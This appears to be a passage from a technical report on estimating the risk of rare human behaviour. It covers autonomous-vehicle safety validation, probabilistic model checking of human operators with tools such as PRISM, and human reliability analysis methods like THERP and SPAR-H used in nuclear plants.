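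They propose replacing learned regions with *contracts*, rules that road users should always obey. A contract might forbid drivers to pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. This approach resembles the legal safety of Koschi and Pek. It also has a statistical advantage that the paper does not discuss. Since a contract is fixed before anyone looks at the data, all traffic to which it applies can be used to estimate how often people break it. The estimate may well be discouraging, because people break traffic rules much more often than once in 100 million.

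### Extrapolating from near misses

Learning from near-collisions can also reduce the amount of data needed. Traffic engineers often measure these by *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, where zero means a collision.

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that extends a distribution beyond its largest observations. Its main result here is that, for a wide class of distributions, values above a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, called generalised Pareto distributions. If y is the amount by which an event exceeds the threshold, the probability of exceeding it by more than y is

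(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how far typical events go beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail decays. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

Suppose engineers film a junction and count every interval under one second as a near miss. A collision is then a near miss that exceeds the threshold by a full second. With σ = 0.15 seconds, the fitted curve gives these results:

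| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that are collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | None |
| −0.1 | 1 in 59,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 790 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 165 |

With 100 recorded near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to reliably distinguish these rows. Errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ, but the estimate can still easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At ξ = −0.15, the fitted tail ends exactly at the point of collision, so collisions have zero probability under the model.

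Songchitruksa and Tarko applied the method in 2006 to video of signalised intersections in Indiana. They found a promising relationship between their estimates and the intersections' crash records, but the margins of error were wide, and they concluded that weeks of video would be better than hours.

More video reduces the statistical error but does not test the main assumption that collisions are simply more extreme versions of near misses. Many near misses stay near misses because somebody saw the danger and braked. If collisions mostly involve people who saw nothing, they come from a different process. A large American study of volunteers with cameras in their cars suggests that this is a real concern. Dingus and colleagues reported in 2016 that driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction was present in almost 90% of the crashes in that study. A curve fitted to the near misses of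 attentive drivers could therefore badly underestimate collisions.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulation can produce dangerous situations on demand, but someone has to work out how often they would occur on real roads. *Importance sampling* does this by making rare events common and then giving each one a smaller weight. If p(x) is the probability of an encounter x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, the collision rate is the average over simulated encounters of

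f(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where f(x) is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a collision happens exactly when another driver cuts in closely and then brakes hard, and these are independent events, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The risk per encounter is one in 100 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 billion encounters to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. If the simulated driver instead does each half the time, a quarter of the encounters end in a collision. Each collision gets a weight of (0.0001/0.5)², or 0.00000004, and the weighted average is again one in 100 million. About 300 encounters give the same precision.

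In real traffic there are many more ways to cause a collision, and it is hard to know which ones to make more common in simulation. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated drivers to find them. These drivers behave normally most of the time but make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments. The change in the probability of each manoeuvre is known, so the weights can correct for it. Training such drivers is difficult because most moments on the road are unrelated to crashes and only add noise. The researchers therefore removed those moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together, so that the networks that choose the manoeuvres learn from safety-critical data alone (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

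Feng and colleagues also tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with virtual traffic. They report that their method speeds up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times, which would reduce the 83 million kilometres from the rule of three to between 830 and 83,000 kilometres.

The method reduces the number of tests needed, but the result still depends on p(x), the model of real behaviour. In the example with 300 encounters, suppose drivers who cut in closely are often angry and brake hard one time in 100. The true risk is then one in a million, 100 times the estimate. And if drivers sometimes cause collisions by a manoeuvre that the simulation lacks, the estimate will omit those collisions however the tests are weighted.

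*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on which Feng also worked, acknowledges that simulation may underestimate risk when its model of the surroundings differs from reality. It proposes that developers prove the remaining risk is below a stated limit, as is already done for aircraft with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To support such proofs, it divides the surroundings into naturalistic variables, such as the weather, whose distributions hardly depend on the system, and adversarial variables, which respond to it strongly. The adversarial variables should be modelled by their worst case within the limits of law and expert knowledge.

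He and colleagues suggest treating the driving of nearby cars as naturalistic and fitting a model of it to ordinary traffic data. This seems optimistic for automated cars. The model can include how drivers respond to the car in front, but its parameters come from people responding to other human drivers. Like the pedestrians at the kerb, drivers may act differently around an automated car, and some people provoke such cars on purpose.

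### What the recordings leave out

The highD recordings cover about 45,000 kilometres of driving, or roughly 450 hours. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appears in them could still occur as often as once every 150 hours. The drones filmed by day in calm, sunny weather, so the data include no driving at night or in heavy rain. Each car is in view for only a few hundred metres, too short to show whether its driver has been weaving for the past hour.

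Pedestrian data are scarcer than driving data. Two of the most widely used datasets, ETH and UCY (named after the universities that made them), together contain about 1,500 people filmed from above. Even if none of them suddenly runs, the true rate could still be as high as one pedestrian in 500. Sudden running is also more likely in some places than others, so footage of students crossing a campus is a poor guide to how children behave outside a primary school.

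The usual way of scoring crowd forecasts hides this weakness. Researchers often have a model produce 20 possible paths for each person and score only the one closest to the path the person took. A model can therefore score well by including a path close to the right one, even if it gives far too low a probability to the movements that matter for a robot.

Fixed sensors can collect much more data. CCAT (2023), a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, describes intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit where sensors record the type, speed and direction of every road user for use in simulations. The sensors run at night and in bad weather and will eventually record some crashes. But they cover only a few places, and a camera above an intersection cannot show that a driver is asleep.

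Cars fitted with cameras solve that problem by filming the driver as well as the road. But this method depends on volunteers, and people who agree to be filmed for months may drive more carefully than those who refuse. Almost all of these collections also lack people's reactions to robots or automated cars, because none were present. These gaps still affect thresholded action sets, because the model has to put dangerous actions on the correct side of the threshold.

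### Reference drivers

Since the probability of rare behaviour is so hard to estimate, regulators and companies also ask whether a good human driver could have avoided the collision, given that another driver had already done something dangerous.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping on motorways, models a competent and careful driver. When another car begins to cut in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

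From these numbers, one can calculate which collisions the driver would avoid. Let v be the difference in speed between the two cars, and suppose the car cutting in keeps a constant speed. The reference driver needs a gap of about

1.45v + v²/15.2

metres when the danger first becomes visible. The 1.45 seconds are the two delays plus half of the time that braking takes to build up. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the gap is 21 metres. The regulation expects an automated car to avoid collisions that this driver would avoid, so it should cope with a gap of 25 metres but may fail at 15.

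This test can use worst-case scenes without requiring the car to avoid unavoidable collisions. If a driver cuts in two metres ahead and brakes, there will be a collision whoever is in the car behind, so engineers can exclude that case because the reference driver would crash too. However, the test only measures how well the car responds, not how often dangerous scenes occur. If close cut-ins are common on some road, a car could pass every test and still have many collisions there.

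Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, uses a more demanding reference called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. The modelled driver's reaction time varies with the situation, because people take longer to respond when another driver's behaviour departs only gradually from what they expected.

In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's software with NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, in 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Arizona. The NIEON driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. This difference of two conflicts shows that the software was competitive with an attentive person, but does little to establish which was better.

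NIEON is useful for judging individual scenes, but Waymo explains that it is hard to use as a benchmark for crash rates. That would require knowing how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, which nobody records. For its crash statistics, the company therefore compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones.

### Waymo's record and the freeway suspension

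In September 2026, Waymo reported that over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Its published rates are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Both rates include crashes regardless of fault, and the human rate is adjusted for where in each city the cars drive.

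The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found a large difference in an independent analysis of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate. The overall average hides this difference. In Waymo's newer figures, injury crashes in Austin are 84% below the human rate. The two Austin results don't contradict each other, because they use different measures and periods.

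This record avoids much of the difficulty that Cheng and colleagues describe. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles contain nearly 5 billion ten-second periods. About 180 injury crashes occurred in that distance, or roughly 4 per 100 million periods. The estimate requires no model of other road users, because the crash count already reflects their behaviour. But the cars must first drive those miles among the public, and the result describes past roads and software versions.

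It also provides little evidence about any one rare scene. Suppose one kind of scene, such as a partly closed road, makes up one mile in 100,000. The 271 million miles then include about 2,700 miles of it. Even if no injuries occurred in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1,100 injuries per million miles, nearly 300 times the human average for all driving. An injury rate that high in these scenes would add only about 0.01 to the overall rate of 0.67.

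California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing repeated incursions into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 while officers were holding back traffic.

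Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had by then stopped its freeway service in California twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The ban is compatible with the good crash record. Waymo says that no collision or injury occurred at the Highway 101 closure, so the incident adds nothing to its crash statistics. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% figure does not compare the cars with human drivers there. Ordinary traffic data rarely contain the behaviour seen at a closure, where workers walk in what is normally a live lane and police officers deliberately block the road.

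To resume freeway service in California, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. By the rule of three, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could stage many of these on a test track, but the bound would apply to real roads only if the staged closures were as varied and confusing as real ones.

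## Human operators in a probabilistic model checker

A person who supervises a machine makes both decisions and mistakes. Training records may show how often drone operators miss an alert, but not which route an operator will choose on a mission nobody has flown before. A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that takes a model in which some steps are free choices, such as the route, and others are random, such as a missed alert, and calculates the highest and lowest probability that something goes wrong. Two of the best known are PRISM, from the universities of Birmingham and Oxford, and Storm, from RWTH Aachen University. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists models of insulin-pump users, pharmacy procedures, air traffic control and drivers among the applications.

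### How free choices enter the calculation

Both programs analyse Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A *scheduler* is a rule that picks an action whenever there is a choice. The rule may depend on everything that has happened so far and may pick at random. Under any one scheduler, only chance remains, so failure has a single probability. The maximum probability of failure is the highest that any scheduler gives, and the minimum is the lowest. As Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, a requirement must hold for all schedulers, so a safety proof needs the maximum.

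Even small models have too many schedulers to try one by one. With 100 states and two actions in each, 2^100 schedulers always take the same action in the same state. The program instead calculates the maximum probability of failure x(s) from every state s:

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

The sum runs over all next states s′. The value is 1 in a failure state and starts at 0 everywhere else, and the program applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. ACAS X's designers computed its table in nearly the same way, but their formula took the lowest cost because the collision avoidance system made the free choices, whereas this one takes the highest risk because the person makes them.

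At least one scheduler that always takes the same action in the same state reaches this maximum. In the model, an operator who varies unpredictably is therefore no more dangerous than one who consistently makes the worst choice.

### Two routes and a missed alert

Suppose an operator sends a drone along route A or route B and misses an alert with probability 0.05. After a missed alert, the drone is lost with probability 0.2 on A and 0.6 on B. The worst scheduler always picks B, which gives a risk of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The best scheduler always picks A, which gives 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the model instead assumes that operators choose A 90% of the time, the scheduler has no choice left to make, and the risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.012.

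The modeller may know only that the miss rate lies between 0.02 and 0.10. Seven misses in 140 alerts would give roughly this range as a 95% confidence interval. The worst case then combines route B with the highest miss rate, giving a risk of 0.06.

| Miss rate | Choice of route | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Unknown | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | A 90% of the time | 0.012 | 0.012 |
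| 0.02 to 0.10 | Unknown | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | A 90% of the time | 0.0048 | 0.024 |

Learning the exact miss rate would lower the bound from 0.06 to 0.03, and learning the share of each route instead would lower it to 0.024. A team that could run only one study would do slightly better to record route choices, provided operators choose the same way on the next mission.

### A tired drone operator

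*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) uses PRISM to plan routes for a surveillance drone with a human operator. The map has six places to photograph. At each one, the operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. In the main settings, a rested operator gets a good image 90% of the time at low workload and 80% at high. After a certain number of images, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by a factor such as 0.7. After a bad image, the drone circles for another 10 time units, while each stretch of road takes 60. At three of the places, the operator also chooses the next road. The researchers had no data on real operators, so they invented numbers that fit general findings on workload and fatigue.

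In the MDP version, each road the operator might choose has a fixed probability, and only the drone's route is left to choose. The model has about 60,000 states. For a mission to visit three of the places, the quickest plan took about 400 time units and entered a danger zone 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the danger zones completely took at least 1,040 time units.

The operator's choice of roads affected the results much more than fatigue did. Under the model's settings, a rested operator succeeds on 85% of attempts overall, and fatigue multiplies that rate by 0.7, to 59.5%. The average number of attempts therefore rises from 1.18 to 1.68, which adds 5 time units per place, while a single unnecessary stretch of road adds 60.

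The other version leaves the operator's choice of roads free. The model is then a *stochastic game*, in which the drone's planner and the operator each make choices and chance determines the rest. The planner looks for the route that does best against the worst possible operator. That operator could send the drone round a loop forever and never let it visit all six places. To exclude such behaviour, Feng and colleagues added a *delegation probability*, the chance that the operator leaves a choice of road to the drone. They argue that this is easier to measure than a preference for each road, because it does not depend on the map. In the three-place mission, the expected time was around 3,500 units if the operator never delegated, and roughly 300 to 500 if the operator delegated at least 40% of the time.

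Feng and colleagues also describe a compromise, the *admissible operating region*, a set of probability distributions over the operator's choices. In the two-route example, the set might allow the operator to choose route B with any probability between 5% and 30%. With a miss rate of 0.05, the risk lies between 0.011 and 0.016. They suggest finding the most harmful distribution in the set and collecting data on whether real operators behave that way. If operators don't, the modeller can shrink the set.

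*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes a similar cycle for shared control of a car. The software learns a coarse model of the person from simulations and checks whether any controller can guarantee safety against it. If none can, the designers refine the model or change which actions the automation controls.

A model checker cannot check whether a model matches what the modeller meant. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* gives the code for both versions of the drone model. In the MDP, a tired operator with a high workload sometimes gets a bad image. In the game, the corresponding line gives "good" for both outcomes, so an operator who is both tired and busy never fails. This looks like a typing error, and the published results may have come from a correct version. It would not make PRISM reject the line,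 because the probabilities still add up to 1. Anyone who reads the code can find the mistake, which supports the demand by Dalrymple and colleagues for models that human auditors can read.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

An *interval MDP* gives each probability as a range. An imaginary player called *nature* picks the actual probabilities from these ranges whenever the model reaches a state, and the verifier assumes that nature makes the worst choice.

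Suppose an operator responds to an alert correctly with probability 0.7 to 0.95, late with probability 0.03 to 0.2, and not at all with probability 0.01 to 0.15. The drone is lost 10% of the time after a late response and 40% of the time after none. To find the worst case, we start with all three probabilities at their lower limits, which add up to 0.74, and assign the remaining 0.26 to the most harmful outcome first. The probability of no response rises to its upper limit of 0.15, and the 0.12 still left raises the probability of a late response to 0.15. The worst-case probability of losing the drone is therefore 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.075.

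Intervals can be too pessimistic because they let several estimates be wrong in the worst direction at once. *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) therefore allows other convex sets. One is the *likelihood set*, which contains the distributions that fit the observed counts nearly as well as the best one and excludes those that put too many estimates at their extremes together. An earlier method for intervals had to list every corner of each set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The paper replaces the list with convex optimisation, so the time needed to check most properties grows only polynomially.

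Even narrow ranges can matter when a process repeats. In one test, four computers reach a common decision through repeated coin tosses, and an attacker controls one of them. With fair coins, a longer series of tosses makes agreement more likely. If the attacker may bias one computer's coin by just 1%, which is hard to detect, the worst-case probability of agreement soon begins to fall as the series gets longer. With a bias of 15%, that probability quickly drops to zero.

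Nature may also be too flexible for a model of a person. Suppose an operator turns left with an unknown probability between 0.2 and 0.8 at each of two junctions, and only a left turn followed by a right turn leads into a danger zone. If the probability is the same at both junctions, the risk is at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If nature can choose a different probability at each junction, the risk can reach 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Most algorithms also let nature choose separately in every state, although a tired operator would probably do worse in all of them. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* notes that calculations are often intractable when these choices are not separate.

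### Drivers in a simulator

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) used these sets in models of individual drivers. Volunteers drove four courses in a simulator, which gave over an hour of data. A sensor recorded their posture, and an app prompted them to answer calls or text while driving. Software grouped recordings with similar roads and postures into 150 clusters, then predicted the next 1.2 seconds of steering from what the driver had done in the same cluster.

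The researchers joined clusters to model a road with a right turn followed by a left turn, with or without an obstacle. For three drivers, they calculated the probability of leaving the road and of finishing without braking, without swerving or without changing lanes. Distraction and obstacles both raised the probability of leaving the road. For one driver whose results they show in detail, the calculated risk was significantly lower with exact probabilities than with either kind of uncertainty set, and highest with intervals.

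The intervals are narrower than the term "confidence level" implies. For an estimated probability p₀ and a confidence level CL, they run from CL · p₀ to (2 − CL) · p₀. At 95%, an estimate of 0.05 becomes 0.0475 to 0.0525, regardless of how many recordings it comes from. A standard 95% confidence interval for five cases out of 100 is about 0.016 to 0.113. An hour of driving contains 3,000 stretches of 1.2 seconds, an average of 20 for each of 150 clusters, so the true uncertainty is probably much larger than the model's.

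The same formula turns an estimate of zero into an interval from zero to zero. If a manoeuvre never occurs in 20 independent stretches, its true probability could still be as high as 14%, but in the model it is impossible. Puggelli and colleagues' algorithms make this hard to avoid because they require any transition with zero probability under one distribution in the set to have zero probability under all of them. The modeller can get round this by adding the missing action by hand, with a tiny lower limit and a realistic upper one. In *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021) drop the requirement and also consider attackers who can raise a probability from zero.

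Cleaveland and colleagues address another source of error in a model of automatic braking. A camera's chance of detecting an obstacle changes with distance, but each state of the model covers a range of distances. They use logistic regression to estimate the variation within a state and widen the interval to include it. In their experiments, models with the wider intervals did not overstate safety, while simpler ones did. Operator models need a similar correction. An average miss rate of 0.05 at "high workload" might combine 0.02 for an operator watching two drones with 0.12 for one watching five.

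Another way to handle unknown parameters, described in a doctoral thesis by Badings (2025), is to treat them as random draws from a population and check a sample of the resulting models. Suppose a team accurately measures the miss rates of 300 randomly chosen operators, and the model meets its risk limit for all of them. By the rule of three, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of operators would exceed the limit. The team would still not know how dangerous the remaining 1% are.

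### A person on a pavement

In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) modelled a person who follows a pavement, avoids obstacles and picks up litter. They used existing tables that score each possible step according to the distance and direction of the nearest objects. The quantal response formula turns these scores into probabilities. When two obstacles are equally near, the tables do not determine which one the person reacts to, so the researchers left this as a free choice. The gap between the maximum and minimum probability shows how much the missing information matters. On a 20 by 20 grid, the gap was large unless the person moved very erratically.

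The analysis also exposed faults in the human model. The simulated people walked in wavy lines because the tables contain no penalty for going round in circles. They also often had a substantial probability of walking off the grid. These faults build up over many steps, so a test of the model's next-step predictions might have missed them.

Adding a robot turned the model into a stochastic game and made it much larger. For an 8 by 8 grid, the model had 16 million states and took 20 hours to build and 3 hours to check. The model for an 11 by 11 grid took 198 hours to build. PRISM can handle MDPs with billions of states by storing them in compressed form, but its version for games had to list every state separately.

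To analyse the larger grid, Junges and colleagues gave the robot's planner control of the person's free choices. This turned the game into an ordinary MDP, which PRISM built in 19 seconds. But it also assumes that whenever the tables leave the person's behaviour open, the person does whatever most helps the robot succeed. The resulting probability of success is therefore a best case and cannot support a safety claim. They also had no data on how people react to moving robots, so the simulated people either ignored the robot or avoided it as if it were standing still.

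This game also simplifies timing by having the person and the robot take turns, which real people do not do. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) uses PRISM to calculate the probability that a farm robot injures someone, and reports a related problem, that people and machines act independently and are difficult to fit to a single clock.

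### Operators with aims of their own

The worst-case operator in a game behaves as if losing the drone were the goal. Real operators usually want something else, such as finishing early. Suppose route B saves an hour, and the operator considers losing the drone as bad as 40 hours of extra work. If m is the miss rate, choosing B raises the probability of a loss by 0.4m, which the operator considers as bad as 16m hours of extra work. The operator therefore prefers B only if m is below 1/16, or 0.0625. If the operator knows their own miss rate, the probability of a loss is at most 0.6 × 0.0625 = 0.0375, compared with 0.06 in the worst case. The 0.0375 bound does not apply to an operator who cares less about the drone.

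When several agents have their own aims, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, by He and Parker, extends PRISM's software for games to find equilibria when the probabilities are intervals. The players move simultaneously, and nature picks the probabilities from the intervals. If two players have opposite aims, nature sides with one of them, and the calculation takes about as long as with exact probabilities. If each player has separate aims, nature becomes an additional player that tries to minimise their combined payoff.

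He and Parker require a *robust equilibrium*, one that remains an equilibrium for every probability in the intervals. Such an equilibrium may not exist. For the drone operator, for example, B is better at a miss rate of 0.05 and A is better at 0.10, so neither is best across the whole range. If there are several robust equilibria, the method selects the one with the highest worst-case total payoff. That seems optimistic for strangers in traffic, who may fail to coordinate on it, as in the merge where both drivers go.

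### Schedulers with too much information

A scheduler's choice can depend on the full state of the model, including facts the person being modeled could not know. Suppose an intruder has one chance to guess a random four-digit code. If the model draws the code before the guess, the code is part of the state, and some scheduler selects the correct guess every time. The maximum probability of a break-in is then 1 instead of 1 in 10,000, which is a correct upper bound but an uninformative one.

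Here the modeller can solve the problem by drawing the code after the guess, since the intruder's choice cannot depend on it. This does not work if the person learns something about the hidden value before choosing. For example, a drone operator may see a blurred image that hints at a hidden fault without proving it.

The general solution is a *partially observable* MDP, in which the scheduler must make the same choice in any two situations that look the same to the operator. Suppose a hidden fault makes either route A or route B dangerous, with equal probability. The operator misses an alert with probability 0.05, and a missed alert leads to a loss with probability 0.6 on the dangerous route and 0.2 on the other. A scheduler with full information always picks the dangerous route, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If the operator cannot detect the fault, a missed alert leads to a loss with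 an average probability of 0.4 on either route, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

This restriction makes the calculation much harder. The program can no longer find the worst action separately for each state, because states that look alike to the person must share an action. The choice may also depend on everything the person has seen so far. If the person sees one of two images at each step, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for a limited number of steps, so any general algorithm probably needs exponential time. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether the maximum probability exceeds a given threshold.

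A verifier can still start with the full-information maximum, because it is an upper bound for every operator who knows less. If a risk of 0.03 is acceptable, the harder calculation is unnecessary. If it isn't, the modeller can examine the worst scheduler to see whether it relies on something the operator could not know. In the example with the hidden fault, that scheduler switches routes depending on where the fault is, which no real operator could do.

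## Nuclear plants: error rates for operators, a defined threat for attackers

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers began estimating how often operators make mistakes, and regulators now use those estimates when they judge whether a plant is safe enough. Plants must also withstand people who want to cause a meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives plant owners a list of what an attacker can do, and the owners must be able to defeat any attack within that list. The NRC does not estimate how likely an attack is.

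### How a mistake enters the risk estimate

A *probabilistic risk assessment* starts with an event that disturbs the plant and follows the successes and failures that could come after it, to find the combinations that damage the reactor core. Suppose a plant loses the pumps that feed water to its steam generators once every ten years, and the backup pumps fail on one occasion in 1,000. The operators then have to cool the core by hand, injecting cold water and letting steam out through relief valves. If they fail with probability 0.02, this sequence damages the core with a frequency of

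0.1 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.000002 per year,

or once in 500,000 years. If they fail with probability 0.34, it is once in about 29,000 years. The NRC's usual benchmark for core damage from all causes is once in 10,000 years, so this one sequence would take up a third of it.

*Human reliability analysis* estimates the probability that operators will fail. Swain and Guttmann drafted the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) and completed it in 1983. An analyst divides a task into steps and looks up a base probability of error for each, such as 0.003 for skipping an item in a short written procedure, or 0.001 if operators tick off the items as they go. The analyst then adjusts for stress and other conditions, and for the chance that somebody notices the error in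 time. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to do this as part of a risk assessment. Many of the base probabilities came from expert judgement, because few records of errors existed.

### When the second operator makes the same mistake

Plants often have one operator check another's work. If each errs with probability 0.01, and their errors are independent, both err with probability 0.0001. But the checker may trust the colleague, or the same faulty instrument may mislead them both. THERP therefore raises the second person's error probability once the first has erred. If N is the ordinary probability, the raised one is

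d + (1 − d) · N,

where d measures how strongly the second error depends on the first. The method has five levels, shown here for N = 0.01.

| Dependence | d | Second operator errs, given that the first did | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

A double error is about 50 times as likely under high dependence as under independence, which is the same effect as the couples had at the kerb. With this dependence, even a perfectly trained checker, with an N close to zero, would remove only half of the risk.

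Swain and Guttmann had no data to calculate d and recommended revising the values when data became available. Analysts have used the same equations for more than four decades. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) propose an alternative to these fixed levels in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*. They apply it to a plant that has lost all AC power, where operators have to carry out several actions in order under growing stress. Their network can represent why one error makes another more likely, but someone still has to estimate its probabilities.

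### SPAR-H and IDHEAS

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC and published in full in 2005, is quicker to use. It has just two base error rates, 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst rates eight conditions, including the available time, stress and the quality of the procedures, and multiplies the base rate by a factor for each.

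Suppose a crew has to diagnose a fault. High stress doubles the error rate, a very complex fault multiplies it by five, and poor procedures multiply it by five again. The combined multiplier M is 50, which would turn a base rate p of 0.01 into 0.5. A multiplier above 100 would give a probability above 1, so when three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses a corrected formula:

pM / (p(M − 1) + 1) = 0.5 / 1.49 ≈ 0.34.

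The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error by 50, from 1:99 to 50:99, so the probability can never reach 1. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* also uses the correction to reduce double counting when conditions overlap. For example, poor procedures also cause stress.

Because the correction applies only from the third unfavourable condition onwards, adding a third one can lower the estimated error probability. For example, a crew with little experience and a badly designed control panel gets a factor of 10 for each, which gives an error probability of 1. If the crew is also under high stress, the combined multiplier rises to 200, the correction applies, and the probability falls to 0.67. This drop is implausible, so analysts have to watch for such cases.

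SPAR-H uses THERP's dependence levels. The analyst chooses one by asking whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close together in time and place, and whether the crew receives new information in between. SPAR-H also suggests a minimum of 0.00001 for the final probability. Without it, four independent errors, each with a probability of 0.01, would have a combined probability of one in 100 million, which is hard to believe for people who share a control room.

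The NRC's own staff have since developed a family of methods called IDHEAS. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe the version for evaluating events and plant conditions. It separates two ways to fail. The crew may make a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating, or it may do everything correctly and run out of time. Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and has 30. On a bell curve, it runs out of time with a probability of about 0.023. If the probability of a mistake is 0.01, the total is

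1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.023) ≈ 0.033,

and most of it comes from the clock.

IDHEAS also mostly adds the effects of bad conditions instead of multiplying them. Factors of 2, 5 and 5 raise the error rate by 1, 4 and 4 times its base value, for a combined multiplier of 10. From a base rate of 0.01, that gives 0.1, less than a third of the corrected SPAR-H figure. The two methods define their conditions and base rates differently, so they would not produce these exact figures for the same crew. But the comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the rule for combining factors, which analysts seldom have the data to test.

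### Predictions against real crews

The International HRA Empirical Study provided some of that data. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and thirteen teams of analysts used different methods to predict how the crews would do, without knowing the results. The NRC published the conclusions in its final report.

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes the scenarios and the crews' results. In one scenario, a tube bursts inside a steam generator, and the crew has to identify the leaking generator and isolate it. In the basic version, one of 14 crews failed to do so in time. In a harder version, a broken steam line hid the usual radiation signals, and seven crews failed.

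Fourteen crews are enough to expose a bad prediction for a difficult action. If the true error probability in the harder version were 0.01, seven or more failures would occur about once in 30 billion such experiments. Results for easy actions are much less informative. One failure in 14 is consistent with any probability from about 0.002 to 0.34, and if no crew fails, the probability could still be as high as 0.19. The study therefore also compared how the methods ranked the actions by difficulty, and whether the analysts had foreseen why crews struggled.

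For some actions, the highest predicted failure probability was around 100 times the lowest. Several methods gave the hardest actions probabilities well below the crews' actual failure rates. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a plant look safer than it is.

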